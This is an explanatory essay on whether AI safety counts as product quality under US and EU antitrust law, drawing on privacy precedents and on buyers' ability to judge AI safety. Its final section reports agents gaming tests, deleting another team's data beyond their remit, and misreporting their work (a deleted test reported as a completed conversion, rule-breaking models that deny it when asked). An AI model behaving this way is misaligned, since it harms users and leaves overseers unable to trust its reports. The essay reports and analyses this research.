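# AI safety as product quality in antitrust law

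## How antitrust counts quality, and what AI safety covers

Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, limits what firms may do to avoid competing with one another. Most antitrust cases concern prices, but buyers also lose when a product gets worse at the same price, and US courts accept this as evidence of harm to competition. Lawyers have already argued over whether privacy counts as part of a product's quality in digital markets. The same question now arises for the safety of AI systems.

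Suppose that several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, agree to release new models more slowly so that they can test each one for longer. Customers wait longer for new capabilities, but the models they get may be less likely to harm them, or to harm someone else. Is the product now worse or better, and for whom?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put a similar question to a panel of antitrust experts in November 2026. The most common answer was that AI companies should not get an exemption, but that guidance from the enforcement agencies would be welcome. One expert objected to letting "non-competition benefits" offset a loss of competition. That objection applies to safety only if safety is a non-competition benefit. If safety is part of what the customer pays for, more safety is the same kind of gain as a lower price. The companies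 have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### The statutes and how courts apply them

US antitrust law has three core prohibitions, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Section 2 forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means. A firm that comes to dominate its market because its product is better commits no offence, as Marar (2024) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids anticompetitive mergers and acquisitions. It is the basis of merger control, in which federal agencies review large deals before they close.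 The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share civil enforcement. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs, including a company's own customers, can also sue, even if the company has satisfied both federal agencies.

Since the late 1970s, courts and agencies have applied these statutes mainly through the consumer welfare standard, judging conduct by its effect on buyers through price, output, quality, choice and innovation. Chapman, in *Antitrust in the Age of AI*, traces the standard to the Chicago School of economics and to Robert Bork's book *The Antitrust Paradox*. In practice, Chapman writes, the standard comes down to consumer surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the price they actually pay. It works well for harms to people as consumers that economists can measure, but badly for other harms. Someone injured by a product they never bought,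 for example, is not a consumer in this sense.

The text of Section 1 covers "every" agreement in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court has long read it to cover only unreasonable ones. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as unreasonable without hearing their justification, because such agreements almost always restrict competition and reduce output. Felstead gives the example of two AI companies that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford to continue safety research. Their agreement is still price fixing, and its good purpose doesn't excuse it. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations of Section 1. According to Marar, the penalties are up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

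Courts judge other restraints under the rule of reason, a fuller inquiry into how the agreement affects competition and why the parties made it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the rule's three steps in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al.* (2018). The plaintiff must first prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefits. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs US college sport, lost at this last step in 2021. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* recounts that the Court agreed that significantly less restrictive rules on paying athletes would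 have served any legitimate purpose just as well.

Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason can decide a case, and it is uncertain which would apply to an agreed slowdown. Felstead analyzes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a developer stops work on any model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities and the other developers stop work on similar models. If each company pauses independently, there is no agreement and Section 1 hardly applies. If the companies sign a contract to pause, they are agreeing to restrict output, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would find the contract illegal per se. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, they would have at least an arguable case for the rule of reason. If a statute requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust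 law.

Marar is less worried about the per se rule in general, arguing that courts have been retreating from it for decades and are very unlikely to apply it to a restraint with complex circumstances. An agreement to delay AI models for testing is surely complex, but it is also an agreement between rivals to supply less for a time, which is close to a classic per se violation. The federal guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors would once have helped companies judge the risk. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, as DLA Piper reported in *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026).

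### Quality in the buyer's account

In American Express, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a plaintiff may prove anticompetitive effects with evidence of "reduced output, increased prices, or decreased quality in the relevant market". The case concerned contract terms that stopped merchants from steering shoppers away from American Express cards. The Court found no violation, noting that the card market's output had grown and its quality had improved while the terms were in force. The plaintiffs had based their case on the fees that merchants paid, so the Court did not need to explain how a plaintiff would prove a fall in quality.

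Some notation makes the idea more exact. A buyer's surplus is

v(q, s) − p

where q is the capability of the AI system, s is its safety, p is its price, and v(q, s) is the buyer's willingness to pay for a system with that much of each. The buyer gains when v rises or p falls.

In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month for an AI agent that works on the files on a computer. The agent would be worth $54 a month to the subscriber if it never went wrong, but each month there is a 1 per cent chance that it deletes work that would cost $400 to redo. The expected loss is $4, so the agent's value, v, is $50 and the surplus is $30. Then a competitor leaves the market, the developer cuts back on testing, and the chance of a deletion rises to 3 per cent. The expected loss rises to $12, v falls to $42, and the surplus falls to $22. The price is still $20, but the subscriber is as badly off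 as if it had risen to $28 with no change in safety. Economists would say that the quality-adjusted price has risen by $8.

The calculation assumes that the subscriber knows the risk. A subscriber who didn't know the risk had tripled would still pay up to $50, and an economist who inferred v from what people pay would find no loss. Chapman notes a similar gap between surplus and well-being in addiction, where people willingly pay for things that may harm them.

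### Defining the market

A plaintiff under the rule of reason has to show harm in a relevant market, which requires first deciding which products compete with each other. Analysts usually do this by imagining that one firm controls a whole group of products, such as all AI coding agents, and imposes a small but significant and lasting price increase of about 5 per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow. The analyst then adds the products those customers would switch to and repeats the test.

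Many chatbots are free, so a test based on a 5 per cent price increase doesn't work for them. In the quality version of the test, the analyst holds the price constant and imagines a small but significant and lasting decrease in quality. The OECD, in *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), called this version "oft-mentioned but rarely applied" and attributed this partly to a lack of data.

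For the subscriber with the file-deleting agent, a 5 per cent price rise would be $1 a month, and the matching fall in safety would be an increase in the chance of a deletion from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent. Few subscribers would notice that increase. Even the developer, with complete records, would need about 28,000 subscriber-months at each rate to tell the two apart by ordinary statistical standards. Converting the fall in safety into dollars also requires knowing the value of the lost work, which varies between subscribers. A price rise needs no such conversion because, as the OECD observes, money has the same value for buyers and sellers.

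The firm's profit is no easier to estimate. A price rise brings in a known sum from every customer who stays. A firm that cuts safety profits by saving costs or releasing earlier, and outsiders can rarely see either. The OECD still thought the quality test useful as a guide to qualitative judgement, but warned that defining markets this way may introduce more subjectivity.

As ProMarket describes, the US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines extended the price test to cover any other "Worsening of Terms". This broader definition does not supply the missing measurements. The guidelines survived the change of administration in 2025, according to The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). An FTC lawyer has said that they are helping the agency assess AI mergers, as Brown reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

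Defining the market is less of a problem in cases about agreements between rivals. In a footnote to the American Express opinion, the Supreme Court noted that it had found such agreements anticompetitive in earlier cases without defining the market precisely, because the parties had agreed not to compete in some way. A plaintiff challenging an agreed slowdown might therefore get past the first step without running either version of the test. That step would be harder for a plaintiff who relied on lower safety in a merger or monopoly case.

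### Whom the safeguards protect

The phrase "AI safety" covers protection against harms to different groups. User-facing safety protects the buyer or user from harm by the system. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice or an agent that deletes its owner's files is unsafe in this sense. Third-party safety protects people who neither buy nor use the system. Felstead's catastrophic risks include models that help someone carry out a cyberattack or contribute to the development of chemical or biological weapons. The victims of either may never have used an AI system.

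One safeguard can protect both users and third parties. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it follows them instead of its user's. A model that resists these instructions protects its user, whose passwords it might otherwise hand over. It also protects strangers whom it might otherwise help the attacker defraud.

Safety counts toward v only to the extent that the buyer values it. Someone choosing an agent has an obvious reason to care whether it deletes their files, but much less reason to pay for a safeguard against attacks on strangers, unless they are motivated by conscience, reputation or fear of a lawsuit. The OECD similarly advises limiting the analysis to the dimensions of quality that consumers indicate they care about, excluding those that an analyst thinks they should care about. This keeps officials from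 imposing their own preferences through the law, but it also excludes safeguards that mainly benefit other people.

Users may disagree about whether even user-facing safety improves a product. The OECD distinguished data security from privacy more broadly. All else equal, no group of consumers would prefer less data security, but tastes in privacy differ, and some people gladly trade data for a better service. Protection against deleted files resembles data security, while a model's refusal to answer risky medical questions is more like privacy, because some users will welcome the caution and others will find the product worse for it.

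Whether the developers' slowdown benefits the subscriber depends on what the extra testing is for. Suppose the delay costs the subscriber $6 a month in capability that has not yet arrived. If the testing brings the chance of a deletion back from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the subscriber gains $8 and comes out $2 ahead. If the testing instead stops the model from assisting cyberattacks on other people, the subscriber is $6 worse off, however many attacks it prevents. An economist could also count those other people's losses, but the consumer welfare standard calls for a narrower calculation.

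### Safety as a harm and safety as a defence

A plaintiff can use the idea that safety is part of quality in a theory of harm, an account of how conduct hurts competition and buyers. The plaintiff would argue that a merger, or a dominant firm's exclusion of a rival, gave developers less reason to compete on safety and so made their products less safe. The European Commission has already treated privacy as a parameter of competition in merger review. The OECD thought that rivals who agreed to limit the privacy they offered could be running a cartel, just as if they had agreed on price, though as of 2018 nobody appeared to have brought such a case.

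Some people already talk about AI in these terms. The Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* summarizes the chief's position, and the Bloomberg Law opinion piece *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* makes the stronger claim that more competition would create safer AI. Both are predictions about incentives, and someone would still have to prove them in a particular market.

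A defendant can turn the same idea into a procompetitive justification, a showing that a restraint improves competition or the product. AI companies would need Felstead's reasoning that commercial pressure tempts each developer to cut corners on safety and that cooperation relieves the pressure. The plaintiff would argue that competition makes AI safer and the defendant that it makes AI more dangerous, but both could be right about different safeguards. Developers may well compete to stop their agents from deleting files, because customers complain about it, while neglecting safeguards for people who aren't customers. That would be a problem for the defendants, because their best argument for cooperating would then concern the kind of safety that counts least in the buyer's surplus.

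The plaintiff and the defendant also have to prove different things. A plaintiff claiming harm must show that buyers value the safety in question, that developers were competing over it, and that the challenged conduct lowered it or will lower it. If the product also became cheaper or more capable, those gains could offset the loss. A defendant offering a justification has nothing to prove until the plaintiff has shown harm, but must then show that the restraint itself leads to a better product or stronger competition. The hard part will probably be explaining why each developer could not have tested for longer on its own. The plaintiff can also answer that a less restrictive measure, such as sharing test results, would have done as much good.

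None of this helps a defendant whose agreement falls under the per se rule. The defendant also cannot rely on the importance of its cause. In the college sports case, the Supreme Court noted that it had consistently refused to exempt restraints merely because they "serve uniquely important social objectives", a phrase Faegre Drinker quotes. The expert who objected on the Chamber's panel thought an older decision, about a society of professional engineers, arguably rules out weighing safety against competition at all.

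## Privacy in merger and monopoly cases

Privacy is the closest precedent for treating AI safety as part of a product's quality. Like safety, it costs a firm money to provide, and buyers can rarely check how much they are getting. Competition authorities have debated since at least 2007 whether a loss of privacy is a loss of quality. Several now accept that it can be, but this view has seldom changed the outcome of a case.

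### Google and DoubleClick

In 2007 Google planned to buy DoubleClick, whose software placed advertisements on other companies' websites and tracked people across those sites. Critics urged the FTC to block the deal, fearing what Google could learn by combining DoubleClick's browsing records with its own search records. The FTC's staff conducted over 100 interviews and reviewed more than two million pages of the companies' documents, and the commissioners then voted four to one to close the investigation.

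In the majority's statement, the Federal Trade Commission (2007) compared privacy to environmental quality and effects on employees, which it said may matter to the country but give the agency no authority to impose conditions on a merger. It also said it had examined privacy as one of the "non-price attributes of competition", and that the evidence did not show the deal would harm privacy. The passage does not present that evidence. The OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024) summarizes the case as rejecting the idea that merger review could consider privacy. That summary leaves out the inquiry into non-price competition, which would have been pointless if merger review could never consider privacy.

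Harbour, the only dissenter, expected the combined data to tip both search and display advertising in Google's favour (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, 2007). In a footnote, she raised the argument that fewer search engines would mean less incentive to compete on privacy. The footnote cites testimony by Peter Swire, who said more directly in a comment for the Center for American Progress that privacy is an important quality of search.

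Harbour also saw a problem that Swire's argument does not solve. The paying customers of Google and DoubleClick were advertisers and website publishers, who stood to gain from more data. She wrote that the people whose data the companies collected had no business relationship with either, so there was "no adequate proxy" for them in the majority's analysis. This was truer of DoubleClick than of Google, whose users had chosen its search engine. People tracked by DoubleClick had only chosen to visit a website, and had little ability to switch to a tracker with a better privacy policy.

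Harbour would have considered conditions, such as a temporary firewall between the two companies' data. But she agreed with the majority that a comprehensive approach to privacy was preferable to one focused on a single company.

### Facebook/WhatsApp and Microsoft/LinkedIn

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014. The Commission explained in its press release, *Mergers* (2014), that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors and that consumers would still have plenty of other messaging apps.

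Many of these apps were free, so the Commission had to ask what they competed on besides price. One factor it found was "privacy and security, the importance of which varies from user to user" (quoted in Esayas, 2017, *Competition in Dissimilarity*). Another was "coolness", according to *Digital Markets in EU Merger Control* (2018) by Ocello and Sjödin, two Commission officials writing in a personal capacity. Developers had begun to launch apps designed around privacy and security, which the Commission took as a sign that users increasingly cared about them. But Ocello and Sjödin say that most messaging apps did not yet compete mainly on privacy.

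The Commission treated the difference between the two apps' privacy policies as one sign that they were not close rivals, which helped the merger. Messenger collected data for Facebook's advertising and WhatsApp did not. Esayas objects that offering better privacy than a competitor is one way of competing with it. WhatsApp had about 600 million users against Messenger's 250 to 350 million, even though it had fewer features and charged a dollar a year in some countries. Esayas attributes WhatsApp's success largely to privacy, though it could have had other causes, such as the app being seen as cool. Esayas does not claim that the Commission would have decided differently.

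The objection still seems logically right, and it would also apply to AI. Under the Commission's reasoning, a merger between a cautious developer and a hasty one would look less harmful because they differ on safety, even though a safety-minded customer might choose between them on that basis.

Facebook had also told the European Commission that it could not feasibly match its users' accounts with WhatsApp's. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for giving misleading information during the review (European Commission, 2017). *Untangling Privacy and Competition* (Bamberger and Corren, 2026) recounts that matching had been technically possible all along, but the Commission left its approval in place.

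The European Commission gave privacy more weight when Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016. According to *Mergers* (2016), its press release on the decision, privacy concerns "as such" fall outside EU competition law, but the Commission can consider them if consumers see privacy as "a significant factor of quality" and the merging companies compete with each other on it. The Commission concluded that privacy was an important part of competition between professional social networks and that the merger could have harmed it. Ocello and Sjödin add that this was especially true in some countries, such as Germany.

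The Commission expected Microsoft to pre-install LinkedIn on Windows computers and build it into Office. LinkedIn would gain members, which would attract still more, until competing networks in countries such as Austria, Germany and Poland could no longer compete. Users who preferred the privacy terms of those networks would then lose that option. Microsoft had no professional network of its own, so the merging companies were not really competing on privacy, and the Commission seems to have applied its test more loosely than it stated it.

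Microsoft won approval by committing for five years to let computer makers leave LinkedIn out, let users remove it, and let competing networks connect to Microsoft's products. None of these commitments set a privacy standard. The fear that LinkedIn would take over the market could have been enough to justify all of them, so it is hard to say that the privacy finding changed the result.

### The German Facebook decision

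Privacy did change the result in the German case. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from requiring users to let it collect data about them from other websites and its other services and combine that data with their Facebook data. The OECD describes the legal theory as exploitative abuse, in which a dominant firm uses its power to impose unfair terms on customers.

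The Bundeskartellamt first found that Facebook dominated the German market for private social networks. It then consulted data protection authorities and concluded that Facebook's terms broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It treated this breach as a manifestation of Facebook's market power. The extra data collected under those terms also strengthened Facebook's position against competitors. The Bundeskartellamt did not have to work out what privacy was worth to users, because the GDPR already defined their rights.

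A regional court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision, doubting that a competition authority could enforce data protection law in this way. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling, and in July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union also sided with the authority on the main point. It held that competition authorities may take the GDPR into account if they cooperate with the data protection authorities, and that a breach may be a "vital clue" that a firm has abused its dominance, depending on the circumstances. The Court added that access to personal data had become a significant parameter of competition, and that excluding data protection from the analysis "would disregard the reality of this economic development".

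The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024. Bamberger and Corren report that by then Facebook no longer required people to accept unlimited data collection in order to use the service.

An American plaintiff could not easily copy the German method, because treating users badly is not in itself monopolization. The method also depends on another law to set the standard. Applying it to AI safety would require a statute with definite duties for developers, and a competition authority that could treat a breach of those duties as an abuse.

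### Google and Meta in the US courts

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington held that Google had unlawfully monopolized general search and the text advertisements that appear with search results. It had done this through exclusive contracts with browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

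The court found a loss of quality for advertisers, who pay for the product. Israel, in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quotes the finding that text ads had "degraded in two ways": advertisers received less information in their reports on search queries, and they could no longer opt out of keyword matching. The court also found that Google had charged them more than a competitive price. Because advertisers lost specific things they used to have, the loss of quality is easier to prove than a general decline. An AI developer would leave similar evidence if it removed the option to approve each deletion before an agent carried it out, but not if it simply tested its agent less.

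The FTC had less success against Meta, formerly Facebook. It sued in 2020, claiming that Meta had built a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. At the start of *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the "wall has since broken down" between social networking and social media, which it thought might once have been separate markets.

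The court defined the market by applying a version of the quality test to Facebook and Instagram, where more ads could count as a rise in quality-adjusted price. A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit* lists the evidence, including an experiment with randomized payments, outages at Meta and YouTube, India's ban on TikTok and TikTok's brief US shutdown. People moved a lot of their time between the apps, so the court put at least TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram.

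This shows that a court can apply the quality test without a price. However, an outage or a ban removes an app completely, so a court can learn from it where people go when they have to leave, but little about whether they would leave over slightly worse privacy.

The FTC also argued that users were paying a higher quality-adjusted price because Facebook and Instagram showed them more ads. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* explains that the court disagreed because the number of ads was only one aspect of quality, the ads had become better, and Meta's apps had continuously improved. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions*, the court reasoned that an attractive ad for something the user wants "imposes a much lower cost" than an ugly and irrelevant one.

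That reasoning works poorly for privacy. Ads usually become more relevant because the company knows more about the person who sees them, so what the court counts as a gain in quality may also be a loss of privacy. The reasoning also lets other improvements offset a loss, which would matter for AI models because they have been getting more capable very quickly.

### The steps of the argument

The argument that a loss of privacy is antitrust harm rests on the same three premises as the one about safety:

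1. Buyers choose products partly for their privacy.
2. Rival firms compete on it.
3. Weaker rivalry lowers it.

Survey answers are weak evidence for premise 1. Ocello and Sjödin ask whether privacy matters when customers choose a product, which calls for evidence of behaviour, such as customers leaving a service after it changes its terms. Some commentators have inferred from people's behaviour online that they don't value privacy. Harbour replied that most consumers do care, and that many who give up information get free services in return, but this concedes that they may prefer the free service. Whether AI buyers would give up anything for safety is a separate empirical question.

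Premise 2 requires a plaintiff to show that firms respond to one another. Esayas cites research on search engines in 2008, when Google, Yahoo and Microsoft each shortened the time they kept user data in response to the others. One company moved first and the rest followed, so an authority that looked at only one moment would have seen different policies and might have concluded that the companies weren't competing on privacy.

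Premise 3 is the hardest, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In 2016, two years after the merger, WhatsApp changed its privacy policy to share data with Facebook despite its earlier promises, which looks like the predicted harm. But in the same year Facebook began to offer end-to-end encryption in Messenger, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message, copying a feature from WhatsApp, which it now owned. Esayas suspects that Facebook would have competed harder against an independent WhatsApp, but accepts that it is difficult to blame the merger for the policy change without more evidence. Esayas also had the benefit of hindsight, whereas the Commission had to predict the merger's effects in 2014.

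### Objections

Separatists, as some writers call them, think privacy should be left to privacy law. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice said that the sensitivity of personal data was "not, as such, a matter for competition law". In the DoubleClick case, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote in his concurring statement that the privacy issues "clearly transcend" the deal. The FTC's majority also worried that imposing privacy requirements on just one company could itself harm competition.

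Integrationists, on the other side, can accept much of this, since they need not claim that competition law should protect privacy as a right. They argue that if companies compete on privacy and a merger ends that competition, buyers lose something the market was giving them, and it shouldn't matter that another law also protects it. A car's brakes, for example, are a matter for safety regulators and also part of what the buyer pays for. Canada's parliament settled part of the question in 2022 by amending the Competition Act to let the Competition Tribunal consider effects on consumer privacy. In 2024 the OECD still found the integrationist view "largely theoretical" and not yet applied in enforcement, except in the German case.

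Measurement is a harder problem. When a product is free, even the size of competitors is difficult to establish. Ocello and Sjödin write that in the WhatsApp case the Commission considered counting downloads, messages and time spent on each app, but found each measure flawed or not meaningful enough. It settled on the share of a panel of users who had opened each app in the past 30 days. That share indicates a competitor's size but does not measure how much privacy it offers.

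Some writers treat the data a company collects as the price of its service, so that collecting more data amounts to raising the price. The analogy is limited because the same location record may be trivial to one person and dangerous to another. It also wouldn't apply to safety, because a subscriber whose AI agent becomes more likely to delete files hasn't given the company anything more.

Users also differ in how much they value privacy, as the Commission found with messaging apps, so someone has to decide whether a change in privacy policy made the product worse. But buyers disagree about most kinds of quality, and firms still compete for those who care about them. The Commission's finding on Germany suggests that an authority can also look for a group with stronger preferences. The German remedy avoids much of the difficulty by letting users refuse the extra data collection, so no one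 has to decide how much privacy is best for everyone. A developer could likewise let users choose how cautious an agent should be with their own files.

Bamberger and Corren object for the opposite reason. They care about privacy and think competition law makes it worse. If an authority regards a dominant firm's data as a barrier to entry, the obvious remedy is to give other firms access, and then more companies hold the same personal information. The commitments in the LinkedIn case fit their argument rather well. The Commission recognized privacy as an important part of competition, then accepted Microsoft's promise to give competing networks access to Microsoft Graph, which let software developers access users' contacts, calendars and emails with those users' consent. The remedy therefore created a new way to obtain personal data.

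Bamberger and Corren find an even sharper conflict where a dominant company protects its users' data by keeping other businesses away from it. Opening the product to rivals then reduces privacy by design. (Apple made a similar argument about security when Epic Games sued it.) They trace both problems to a confusion about markets. Companies such as Meta earn their money by predicting people's behaviour for advertisers, and stronger competition in that business gives each company more reason to watch people closely. They therefore want governments to regulate the collection and use of personal data directly.

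In a 2021 joint statement, the UK's competition and data protection authorities rejected the idea that competition and privacy conflict. Some cases support their view. When Google bought Fitbit in 2020, it promised the European Commission that it would keep data from Fitbit's devices separate from the data it used for advertising. Bamberger and Corren accept that competition and privacy were aligned in that case and in the German one, but consider such cases rare.

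Their argument about remedies shows that winning an antitrust case may not help the people it was supposed to protect, though it does not show that a merger between two companies that really compete on privacy is harmless. In AI, a court might try to restore competition by ordering a dominant developer to share its model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. Customers would have more suppliers, but there would also be more copies of the weights to steal.

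### When one person's data is about someone else

Using a product often reduces other people's privacy as well as the user's, but the analysis so far assumes that only the person who chooses the product loses privacy. Someone who uploads a photograph, an address book or the results of a genetic test also reveals facts about friends and relatives. Economists call this a data externality, because some of the people harmed had no say in the disclosure.

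Esayas presents WhatsApp before the merger as the privacy-friendly choice, but even then it stored the phone numbers in its users' address books. Some of those numbers must have belonged to people who had never installed the app. Bamberger and Corren note that technology companies build dossiers on nonusers as well as users.

Suppose each user of a messaging app has 200 contacts, 50 of whom don't use the app. Uploading the address book saves the user trouble worth $1 a month. It also shows the company whom the user knows, and this loss of privacy harms each contact by 2 cents a month. The upload therefore does $4 of harm a month for a $1 benefit, but the harm falls entirely on other people. If one app uploads address books and another doesn't, the user will prefer the one that does.

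Now suppose that everyone uploads, and that each user appears in the address books of 150 others. Each user gains $1 and loses $3, so they would all be $2 better off if nobody uploaded. No user can fix this by switching to the more private app, because they would give up the $1 and still lose the $3 as long as the other 150 people kept uploading.

An economist studying these users' choices would conclude that they preferred the app with less privacy. A company that offered more privacy would lose customers, and a merger that removed that company from the market would appear harmless. The first two premises of the privacy-as-quality argument fail here, even though every user has lost privacy they value.

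The consumer welfare standard could in principle count the $2 loss if someone found a way to measure it, because it falls on users of the product. The standard doesn't count the loss to the 50 contacts who don't use the app. A consent form wouldn't help them either, since the user would be consenting to share other people's numbers. The contacts are in the same position as the people DoubleClick tracked, for whom Harbour could find no proxy.

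Third-party safety has the same structure. A model that answers more questions about computer security is more useful to honest customers, but the occasional attack it assists harms third parties. Proof that developers were competing hard for those customers could then also show that competition was making third parties less safe.

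## Whether AI buyers can see safety and will pay for it

The argument for counting privacy as quality depends on buyers knowing how much privacy they get and choosing products partly for it. As of December 2026, AI buyers can look up how often many models cheat or help with dangerous requests. There is much less evidence that they choose the models that do well, or would pay more for them.

### What buyers can compare

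Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new releases and publish every result. They keep the test items private so they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. An agent can cheat by tampering with the program that scores it, by reaching its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or by crossing a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage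 shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
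| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table, such as Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Neon, mean little to a buyer, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The developer's name is also a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

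Models rank differently depending on the kind of safety being measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions (prompt injection). A buyer who wants the safest model therefore has to decide which kind of safety matters to them.

The tracker also covers third-party safety. Two benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards gets the model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on each of these benchmarks but for only 20 on cheating, so buyers can compare more models on the danger to third parties than on the danger to their own work.

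The company pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Most other safety data comes from developers' own documents, which few customers are likely to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate pages on biological threat modelling, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, "Blocker Deception" and many other topics. Someone choosing a coding agent would have to work out which topics matter to them, then find the same information for competing products.

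### Safety as a credence attribute

Economists distinguish features by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can check a search attribute, such as price, before buying. Buyers learn about an experience attribute, such as the taste of a meal, by using the product. They cannot judge a credence attribute even after using the product. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether it was necessary.

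Some failures of AI agents are easy to notice. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 as having caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and calculating failure rates would require knowing how many people used the agents. But the complaints show that users notice damage and tell others about it.

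Buyers can notice a failure without knowing how likely it was. The subscriber in the earlier example has an agent with either a 1 per cent or a 3 per cent chance each month of deleting valuable work. Even at 3 per cent, about 69 per cent of subscribers would go a whole year without a deletion, and they could not tell from their own experience which agent they had bought.

Other failures stay hidden because the agent reports success. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent severely misrepresented what it had achieved. One agent that was converting a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. The customer might discover the missing test months later, when the software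 breaks, or might never connect the breakage to the missing test.

Buyers can't reliably judge a model's safety by asking it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The models had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

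*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the market can settle on low quality even when every certificate is truthful. Two firms each choose between an unreliable AI system and a reliable one. The reliable system makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to build and run. A firm that builds it can buy certification, and then the two firms compete on price. Only some users understand the certificate. The others choose by price, speed and familiarity and ignore reliability, although they benefit from it if they buy the reliable system.

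The reliable system's average advantage in the eyes of buyers is

λv − ℓ

where λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, v is what the added reliability is really worth to a user, and ℓ is the cost to the user of a slower system.

Suppose reliability is worth $12 a month to each user, the slowness costs each user $1, and the reliable system costs $2 more per user to run. If only a quarter of users understand the certificate, the average perceived advantage is $3 − $1 = $2. The reliable firm can charge $2 more than its rival and keep half the market, but that only covers its higher running costs. Nothing is left towards the cost of building the system, so neither firm builds it. Yet each user of the reliable system would have gained $12 − $1 − $2 = $9 a month. With half the market using it, the benefit would average $4.50 over all users, and the system would have been worth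 building at any cost below that.

Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both firms choose low quality, even though buyers and firms together would be better off if one firm chose high quality. If half of users could read the certificate, the reliable firm could recover a little over $1 of building costs per user in the market, so some improvements would become profitable.

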